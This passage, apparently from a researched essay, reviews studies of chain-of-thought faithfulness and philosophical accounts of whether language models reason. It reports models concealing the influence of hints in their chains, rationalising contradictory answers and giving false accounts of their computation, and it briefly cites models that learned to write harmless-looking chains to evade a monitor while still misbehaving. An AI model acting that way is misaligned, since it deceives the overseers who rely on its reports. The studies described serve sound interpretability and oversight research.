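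Young also searched the chains and the final replies separately for telltale words. On average, they appeared in about 87.5% of the chains and 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in 93% of the chains and none of the replies. Young reads this as suppression, but replies that give only the answer and a short justification would produce the same figures. Either way, people who see only the reply, as most users of commercial models do, learn much less about the hint than they would from the chain.

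### Contradictory answers without a hint

Few real prompts contain a professor's guess at the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions in the written steps for ordinary questions. They asked each question both ways, as in "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", and filtered out pairs for which answering Yes to both or No to both could be consistent.

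One pair of questions compared the Ajay River, in India, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No 198 times out of 200. In a typical chain, it wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. By that argument the salt flat is south of the river, but when asked whether it is, the model answered No 126 times out of 200. This time it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks passable alone, and the problem is visible only when the two are compared. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about models that agree with whatever view a user expresses.

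Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned at least 5 points towards Yes or towards No.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

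In the 2026 revision, GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04% (two pairs) with it. Raising its thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens increased its rate slightly, because it sometimes made up reasons for a Yes or a No where it had declined to answer under the lower limit.

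Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to acknowledge three hints in four but contradicted itself on only two pairs in 4,834. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the hint test counts only answers that a cue has apparently switched, whereas the paired test counts every pair, including the many where the model knows the answer. The paired test also misses any omission that doesn't lead to a strong contradiction. Its rate of 0.04% therefore doesn't mean that 99.96% of the chains were faithful.

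Some contradictions may also have a cause other than a leaning towards one answer. For some pairs of questions, the model gave the same film different release dates, whichever suited the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that a question's wording might affect which date the model recalls, and that the date might then determine the answer. In that case, the date in the chain would be the one the model used. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because the contradictions are systematic and partly because probes could detect some of the leaning in the activations before the chain began. The probe results support an early influence on the answer, but they can't measure its strength.

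### How complete an explanation has to be

In July 2025, Barez and colleagues argued that written steps are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for trustworthy interpretability, by which they mean a reliable understanding of how a model reaches its outputs. The claim that steps are not necessary is easy to accept, since researchers traced how Haiku gets 95 from a prompt it answered without writing any. Whether steps are sufficient is disputed, and much of the evidence that they are not comes from hint tests.

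On their account, a faithful explanation has to be complete, meaning it discloses all the relevant causes of the answer. They did not require it to match every internal operation, and in a November 2026 revision they require only the "critical" causes. They also lower their count of papers that rely on written steps to show how a model works, from 244 in 1,000 to 217.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network does many things in parallel, so any step-by-step account of it in prose has to leave things out. They repeated the test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the chains failed. They then offered three kinds of evidence that many of those chains were more faithful than the test suggested.

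One test replaced a failed chain with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so those answers had depended on the chain. But the pupil's 85 also depends on the working, and a reader can't learn about the teacher from that dependence.

They also had each model write 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains names the hint. For the professor's hint and k = 16, this reached nearly 90% with Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% with the other two models. Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign that the chains were merely incomplete. A rise is bound to happen, though, if a model names the hint now and then. When each chain does so with probability p, the chance for k chains is

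1 − (1 − p)^k

which is 89% for p = 13% and k = 16. They reply that chance would produce similar growth for every hint, whereas hints in tags or visual marks hardly rose at all. But p may simply be lower for those hints. At p = 0.5%, sixteen chains give only 8%. In any case, a user normally reads one chain, not the best of sixteen.

Their most persuasive experiment separates two routes from the hint to the answer. Let p(question, chain) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after a particular question and chain. Then

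direct effect = p(hinted question, plain chain) − p(plain question, plain chain)

indirect effect = p(plain question, hinted chain) − p(plain question, plain chain)

where the hinted chain is one that the model wrote after seeing the hint but that never names it. In the pupil's case, the indirect effect is what happens when someone who has heard nothing about the teacher continues from the working without the carry. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, and sometimes it exceeded the direct effect. The hint had worked partly through the steps, so the chains were not just decoration for an answer already fixed. The pattern was less uniform in larger models. With the answer in tags, Qwen3-32B's chains made the hinted answer less likely.

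The labels used in these experiments are unreliable because the model that assigned them agreed poorly with human readers about which chains mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava still reached the same conclusions when they repeated the first kind of test on chains that contained no hint words.

Barez and colleagues reply in one sentence of the 2026 revision, granting that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but maintaining that any notable degree of it is dangerous. They also now distinguish steps that actively mislead from steps that are "lossy, not false". The distinction is useful, but they put Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 in the milder group.

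The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what an explanation is for. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training text and then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can use the textbook argument to check this diagnosis, wherever the argument came from, but needs to know about the copying to decide whether to trust the model with the next patient.

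No explanation can list everything that would have changed an answer. The pupil's answer would also have changed if the sum had been 36 + 58, but any reader already knows that. A reader of the working would not suspect that the teacher's remark mattered. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that an explanation has enough detail if an observer could use it to arrive at the same answer. The pupil's working passes that test, since it leads to 85. It fails a harder test, because a reader who has only the working would wrongly expect the pupil to get 85 again with no teacher around. A reasonable standard is that an explanation should include whatever readers need to predict what the system would do in the other cases they care about.

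### Picking out the steps that mattered

Du and colleagues tested whether someone reading the chain closely could tell which steps were decisive and so deserved more weight. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the probability that the model would end with its original answer. To estimate this, they let the model continue 50 times from the point before the step and 50 times from the point after it, and compared how often it reached that answer.

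In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in sentences that look equally promising on the page. The first was about the set-up of the problem, and the probability did not change. The second was about the coordinates of one point, where the model found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

Important steps, those that reliably changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points, made up only about 2% of the steps in chains from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model running without its thinking mode. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps, the best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Of the steps that trained judges were most confident about, 55% to 60% were important in chains that ended in a wrong answer, but only 8% to 16% were in chains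 that ended in a right answer. Part of this difference may be because the important step in wrong solutions was often the one that announced the answer, which is easy to spot.

The study used no human judges, so it doesn't establish how well a human expert would do. Its measure also differs from what most readers mean by importance. If a model always carries the 1 correctly, it will reach 95 every time it is stopped just before the carry and allowed to continue. The carry therefore scores zero, even though the sum would be wrong without it. Du and colleagues accept this and treat such a step as logically necessary but uninformative about how the model reached its answer. A mathematically trained reader can often see which steps a solution needs, but the text gives much less help in finding where this model could easily have written something different.

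Du and colleagues applied the same measure to a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode on, 100 anecdotes in which most readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model almost always agreed with the cue, and the share of responses containing at least one important step was only 15%, compared with 58% when there was no cue. So in most of the cued responses, no step had much effect on the answer, including any step that mentioned the cue. A chain can therefore pass the hint test by mentioning the cue even if its steps had little effect on the answer.

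### Predicting the answers to altered questions

Counterfactual simulation measures how well a model's chain lets a reader predict its answers in other cases. A simulator, either a person or another language model, sees a question, the model's chain and its answer, then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of the question. A second simulator predicts without seeing the chain, and the difference between their scores shows how much the chain helped. In the pupil's case, the altered question could be the same sum without the teacher's remark. If the pupil's working read "the teacher got 85, so I left out the carry", a simulator would predict 95.

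*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes experiments that alter a model's inputs without needing a planted hint. Some of the resulting chains contained no false reasons but omitted important parts of the decision, so a reader could not have predicted what the model did. With Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, adding interpretability tools gave no better results than the transcript alone, so current tools can't easily fill this gap.

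Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used the measurement as a training signal. They rewarded chains that led a simulator to the right prediction. When a chain misled the simulator, they had the model rewrite it, for instance to say that a cue had influenced the answer, and then trained the model on the new version. A model could not score well by citing the cue every time, because that would mislead the simulator whenever the cue had made no difference. The training did not discourage the model from following cues, so it could go on deferring to professors as long as it disclosed this in its chains.

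For questions with cues, Hase and Potts scored the simulator by multiplying the share of influenced answers it correctly identified by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified, then taking the square root. A simulator that labels every answer as influenced therefore scores zero. Training raised this score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B. It worked better than asking for more reasoning or describing the test to the model in the prompt.

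They also tried more ordinary changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. They kept only the altered questions on which the simulator and the model would give different answers, so the simulator had to learn something from the chain to predict correctly. On these questions, training raised accuracy by only about 2 points. The models seem to have learned mainly to disclose a recognisable kind of influence, and much less about giving explanations that also apply to other questions.

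Hase and Potts trained models with cues in favour of an answer, and the improvement did not extend even to cues against one. A model trained this way might disclose that a professor had recommended option C, but not that a professor's warning had steered it away from B.

Other rewards for chains can make them more misleading. Barez and colleagues cite work in which Baker and colleagues penalised models when a monitor found signs of misbehaviour in their chains. The models learned to write harmless-looking chains while continuing to misbehave. Hase and Potts' reward is harder to satisfy in this way because it compares what a chain leads a reader to expect with what the model does. But it makes that comparison only for the alterations that somebody thought to include.

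## What counts as reasoning

Two researchers could agree on how a model got 95 for 36 + 59, and on whether any written step affected the answer, and still disagree about whether it had reasoned. Philosophers disagree about what reasoning is even in people, and a process may count as reasoning on one account but not on another.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) used "inference" to mean reasoning from beliefs to beliefs. In his example, a man wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. He makes this inference quickly and without much effort, but consciously and voluntarily. Boghossian set aside anything more automatic.

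One belief can also cause another without any inference. Boghossian's example is a habitually depressed man whose thought "I am having so much fun" causes him to think of all the suffering in the world. Boghossian proposed the *taking condition* to explain what is missing. In an inference, the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. The depressed man does not do this, unlike the man who remembers the rain.

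In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) reject Boghossian's further arguments for the taking condition. One is that the condition explains why nobody can go straight from the basic axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians centuries to prove. Nobody can take the axioms to support the theorem without seeing a proof or hearing of one. McHugh and Way reply that this explains one impossibility by another, and that whatever stops people from seeing the support directly could equally stop them from drawing the conclusion directly. They reply similarly about the depressed man. Boghossian admits that a belief about support also has to cause the conclusion in the right way, and McHugh and Way expect an account of the right way to exclude the depressed man without the taking condition.

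The condition may also lead to an infinite regress, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose a woman adding 36 and 59 knows that 6 and 9 make 15 and concludes that she should carry 1. The condition requires her also to believe that getting 15 supports carrying 1. If that belief is another premise, she must also believe that the larger set of premises supports the conclusion, and so on.

Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argued that it doesn't help to treat the extra belief as a rule that guides her. If the rule is general, such as "carry 1 when the ones come to ten or more", she has to work out that it applies to this sum, which is another inference. If the rule covers only this sum, she presumably derived it from a general rule, since she can add endlessly many pairs of numbers, and that is another inference too. The same endless series of inferences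 would arise if an unconscious part of her mind did the work.

Wright concluded that some steps in thinking must be legitimate without the thinker, or any part of the thinker, registering that they are. He saw no reason to deny that such steps can be inferences, so he proposed dropping the taking condition. On what he calls the Simple Proposal, a person infers a conclusion if she accepts the premises and, for that reason, moves to accept the conclusion. Wright compares this to someone who goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. She acts for those reasons without also having to think that they are good ones. A child or a clever dog can act for reasons without the concept of a reason, and McHugh and Way likewise object that the taking condition seems to demand too much of children and animals.

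Wright's proposal depends on the notion of a person's actual reason for something, which he could not explain. Bad habits make the difficulty worse. A pupil who always forgets the carry surely infers 85 from the digits in front of him. Wright explains basic inference by saying that people who didn't broadly follow its rules would not count as having beliefs. That may work for sound rules, but it doesn't cover the pupil's rule, because nobody has to forget carries to have beliefs. Wright acknowledged both problems and left them open.

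McHugh and Way keep a weaker condition, that a person who infers a conclusion is committed to the premises supporting it. This means that her inference is defensible only if the premises do support it. A pupil who carries the 1 without thinking about why can have this commitment. But McHugh and Way point out that people are committed in the same weak sense to everything they do and think, so the commitment cannot distinguish inference from other transitions.

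### Rules built into the mind

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum looked to psychology for the difference between inference and association. Someone who eats a banana every morning may come to associate the thought of tomorrow's banana with the thought of eating something yellow. Argument won't break this association, but repeatedly having one thought without the other will weaken it. An inference does respond to evidence, so a person who discovers that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana.

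They explain the difference by rules built into the mind. The step from one thought to another is an inference if it meets three conditions:

- Both thoughts have parts arranged in a structure, as a sentence has words.
- A built-in logical rule leads from thoughts with the first structure to thoughts with the second, whatever the thoughts are about.
- No intervening factor is responsible for the step.

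One such rule leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q". A mind might also have a built-in routine that goes straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't count this as inference, because it is about rain and streets, not the structure of the thoughts. In either case the person doesn't need a belief about the rule, so the regress never starts. They also allow that a rule can be built in even if tiredness or lack of memory often stops the mind from following it.

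They cite a 2012 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues as evidence that people make such inferences unconsciously. Participants saw a statement of the form "if p, then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. This made q easier to process. When participants saw q instead, p did not become easier to process. A simple association between p and q should have worked in both directions, so the result favours the explanation that participants applied a rule.

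The requirement that thoughts have a sentence-like structure is more doubtful, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mostly assume it. It seems to exclude an animal that uses a mental map to find a new way home. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a more inclusive account, defended by Buckner, that requires neither sentence-like thoughts nor strictly logical rules. On this account, a system reasons if it applies procedures that generalise to new cases and depend on how its representations are structured, rather than just retrieving memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. Column addition is such a procedure, because the rule for carrying works for any digits. However, this account seems to include too much, since a pocket calculator also applies a general procedure.

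### Reasons a speaker can be held to

The philosopher Robert Brandom started from what people do when they give each other reasons. Muhammad explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* that, for Brandom, a person who asserts something undertakes a commitment. Others can draw out its consequences, ask her to defend it and point out where it conflicts with her other claims. Suppose a pupil claims that 36 + 59 is 85, and the teacher points out that 85 − 59 is 26. The pupil must then withdraw the 85 or dispute the subtraction. On this view, a reason is a claim that can entitle somebody to another claim, and a person who gives one is answerable for it.

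Muhammad tested whether a language model meets this standard in a conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. He asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude recommended regulating them instead, partly because they can provide "genuine comfort". He then asked it to suppose that long-term studies had found that these companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude acknowledged the conflict and granted that a ban would be easier to defend if the harms were severe, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concluded that it had described a revision without making one.

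One conversation is weak evidence, and Muhammad had made up the studies for the sake of argument, so a careful person might also have answered with an "if". He concedes that his standard is strict and that people often forget what they said or gloss over a change of mind. Any such test is also limited in what it can establish about reasoning, because Brandom's account concerns what speakers owe one another. A woman who adds 36 and 59 in her head owes nobody an explanation until she announces the result.

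### Verdicts on the five cases

Three of the five ways to arrive at 95 involved devices and two involved people. Several of these accounts require beliefs, so applied to the original cases, they would mostly separate people from machines. The table is therefore based on a hypothetical woman who uses all five ways. The fourth column is Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account and the fifth is Buckner's.

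| What the woman does | Taking condition | Simple Proposal | Logical rules | General procedures | Giving reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers that the answer is 95 (stored answer) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Recites memorised working without following it (stored working) | No | No | No | No | Only if she can defend it |
| Adds in her head and says only "95" (unshown calculation) | Yes, if she takes her results to support the answer | Yes | Yes, if she applies a remembered rule | Yes | Not until someone asks |
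| Adds on paper, using the 1 she wrote | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes |
| Works out 36 + 60 − 1, then writes column addition (after-the-fact steps) | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes |

The conditions in the second column come from pupils who carry the 1 because a teacher told them to. Such a pupil gets the right sum, and on Wright's proposal he infers it from the digits. It is much less clear that he also takes the 15 to support writing a 1 in the next column. A defender of the taking condition could accept a very vague sense of support as enough, but the vaguer that sense is, the less the condition adds to Wright's proposal.

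The conditions under "Logical rules" arise because addition is about numbers. A direct routine from 6 and 9 to "carry 1" resembles the routine from rain to wet streets, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would not count it as inference. But the woman may think "if the ones come to ten or more, carry 1" and also think that these ones come to 15. The logical rule then leads from these two thoughts to carrying. Similarly, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count "red, so coloured" as an inference only if the person also uses the thought that red things are coloured. Oddly, this means someone could stop inferring through practice. A beginner who applies the remembered rule infers that she should carry, but she may no longer infer this once carrying has become automatic.

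In the last row, "Yes" for the first four accounts refers to 36 + 60 − 1, which is how the woman got 95. The columns she wrote are a false report of how she got it. If she worked through them as she wrote, she inferred the answer a second time, after she already had it. On the Brandom-style view, the columns count as her reasoning because they entitle her to claim 95 and she can defend them.

The memorised working is harder to judge on that view. The woman commits herself to every line by reciting it, and the lines do support 95. But if someone asks why she carried a 1 and she doesn't know, she cannot defend her claim, even though it is true.

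If devices replace the woman, the lookup table and the stored working still don't count as reasoning on the first four accounts. The pocket calculator has no beliefs, so it doesn't meet the taking condition or Wright's. It doesn't meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's either, because the rule that takes it from 36 + 59 to 95 is arithmetical and wired in, even though engineers build the calculator from logic gates. It does seem to reason on Buckner's account, at least as Millière and Buckner state it for language models. Many people will see that as a reason to require more, such as the flexibility of the animals the account was meant for. On the Brandom-style view, none of the devices gives reasons, because people hold the owner or the manufacturer responsible for a wrong sum, not the machine.

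On each of the first four accounts, someone who adds in her head can reason without showing any steps, and merely reciting correct working does not count as reasoning. Written steps matter directly only on the Brandom-style view, which also requires the speaker to be able to defend them.

### Positions on language models

Much of the disagreement about whether language models reason comes from differences between these accounts. Millière and Buckner conclude in their survey that the case that language models reason is weak on accounts that require beliefs and endorsement, because whether the models have beliefs is controversial. On accounts that require only the right kind of transition between representations, they find growing evidence that the models can reason in principle, if not always in practice.

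Some of that evidence comes from a transformer that Wu and colleagues trained in 2025 to follow variables through short programs. For example, if a program sets a to 7, b to a and c to b, the network has to find that c is 7. The network relied on shallow shortcuts early in training, but later developed a mechanism that passed values along the chain whichever letters and numbers appeared. Interventions on its activations confirmed that it used this mechanism. Millière and Buckner regard this as a clear case of a general procedure, but leave open whether it meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's stricter conditions.

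Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models trained on ordinary text can form a general mechanism for simple logical arguments, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the network sometimes overrides it. Similarly, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, as with "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers". If people can reason despite such failures, then the failures don't show that a system cannot reason.

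Sceptics also argue that models merely predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because the goal of a model's early training is not a complete description of what the trained model does. A person who trained only to pass arithmetic tests could still learn to add.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) reply to the related claim that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do, so there is no need to suppose that models represent the world. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from Othello games. Its moves were nearly always legal, though there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised every position. Researchers used probes to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they changed the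 activations for a square, the model's next moves changed to suit the altered board.

This is strong evidence that the model represents the board, but a system can represent something without reasoning about it. Later research described by Millière and Buckner suggests that Othello-GPT tracks the board with many local and sometimes conflicting rules, much like the bag of heuristics that others found for addition. Such a model has done more than memorise, but it has no single general method. Goldstein and Levinstein also leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, so their argument does not establish that a model could meet the taking condition.

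Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model doesn't need understanding to reason. They hold that reasoning models solve problems by imitating a person thinking out loud and by testing and correcting what they have written. People also learn much of their reasoning by imitation, and most pupils can carry a 1 when adding long before they know why it works. Kempt and Lavie admit that reasoning without common sense or experience of the world is brittle, but they think it is still reasoning. They also think that critics who compare models with Newton set a standard most people would fail.

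They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information "by virtue of one's own intellectual capacity", and add that it can be purely behavioural. By this definition, Block's string-searching machine reasons, unless its programmers' capacity doesn't count as its own. But if that capacity doesn't count, the definition isn't purely behavioural. The same problem arises for a model that prints stored working.

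Kempt and Lavie may also underrate the models' ability to correct mistakes. They write that a single wrong step will carry through to the output, but GPT-OSS-20B openly corrected most of the mistakes that the Brown University researchers inserted into its sums.

Kambhampati and colleagues start from the same resemblance to human thinking and draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They accept that models often do better when they write steps first, but call the usual explanation a "cargo cult" one, because the text may resemble reasoning only in its form. They suggest treating the steps as text that improves the prompt. If T is the task and A is the added text, A is useful whenever

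Pr(correct answer given T + A) > Pr(correct answer given T)

and nothing in this requires A to make sense to a reader. They mention that R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek-R1 that mixed English and Chinese in its steps, performed better than the version DeepSeek trained to be more readable. The models that solved mazes after writing the steps for a different maze fit this description too.

But the inequality also holds for steps that work exactly as they seem to. A pencilled 1 makes a person more likely to get 95 because she reads it as a carry. The inequality is therefore a good reason not to infer thought from how the text looks, but it is not a reason to think that models don't reason.

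Kambhampati and colleagues also propose that reinforcement learning gradually turns reasoning into retrieval, so that the model later needs less trial and error to produce correct answers. The same could be true of a pupil who practises with an answer key until she gets every sum right the first time. She may have memorised the sums or learned to add, and we could only tell which by giving her new sums.

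Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, assumes that models reason and tries to establish where. Wang compares three hypotheses: reasoning happens mainly in the written steps, mainly in the activations, or in neither, with the gains coming simply from more computation. If it happens mainly in the steps, changing their content should affect answers more than changing anything else. If extra computation explains the gains, other ways of adding it should work about as well, as rows of dots do on some tasks.

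Wang then compared methods of each kind on three models, using equal amounts of computation. On school maths problems, methods that work on the activations did better than the best alternative by 1.9 percentage points. On questions that required the model to look up information according to a written plan, methods that work on the written steps did best, by 2.3 points. On harder mathematics, extra computation did best, by 3.4 points. In a further test, corrupting the text while preserving the relevant activations did less damage than the reverse on the school problems, but more damage on the questions with a written plan.

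The title is therefore stronger than the conclusion that researchers should study activations by default and expect exceptions. Even that conclusion is slightly stronger than margins of two or three points can support. The contrast between text and activations is also partly artificial, because a model can use a written 1 only by turning it into activations, which then affect what it writes next. For a model that depends on its written steps, the reasoning seems to be in the whole cycle of text and activations. Haiku's one-word answer of 95 has no written steps, so if Haiku reasoned at all, it did so in its activations.

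### Disagreements about facts and about the word

It is useful to ask whether any further experiment could settle a disagreement. Experiments can help establish whether a model adds by a general method or by many overlapping rules, whether its answer depends on a particular written step, and whether it still adds correctly with new numbers. Disagreements about these questions are about facts, even when people express them as disagreements about reasoning.

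By contrast, everyone could accept that Haiku got 95 by combining a rough size with a last digit, using small memorised tables along the way. This would probably be reasoning on Buckner's account, because the same features work for many different sums. It probably would not be on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, because the features don't seem to be sentence-like thoughts and the rules are not logical ones. More data about Haiku could correct the description, but if both sides accept it, they disagree only about what to call the process.

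Kempt and Lavie disagree with Kambhampati and colleagues partly about definitions and partly about facts. Both sides think that models imitate the form of human reasoning, and neither credits them with human understanding, so whether the imitation counts as "reasoning" is largely a matter of definition. But Kempt and Lavie also claim that a model uses its own text to support further steps, which Kambhampati and colleagues doubt. That is a factual question, and the answer varies between tasks. Results on the small puzzles of Kudo and colleagues favour Kempt and Lavie, while results on the mazes favour Kambhampati and colleagues.

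Part of the argument over the taking condition is also about terminology. Wright says anyone who likes can reserve the word "inference" for steps that meet the condition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use a separate term, "rich" inferential transitions, for steps that the person is also disposed to endorse with a "therefore". But the regress doesn't depend on terminology. If Wright is correct, no thinker could meet the condition at every step.

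The choice of word still has practical effects. Kambhampati and colleagues fear that people who call the steps "thoughts" will trust answers they cannot check, while Kempt and Lavie fear that people who call the models parrots will underestimate the risks. Muhammad worries that if an institution treats a model's explanation as a justification, the people who ought to answer for a decision may avoid doing so. That danger would remain even if everyone agreed that the model had reasoned, because a system that reasons well may still be impossible to hold to account.
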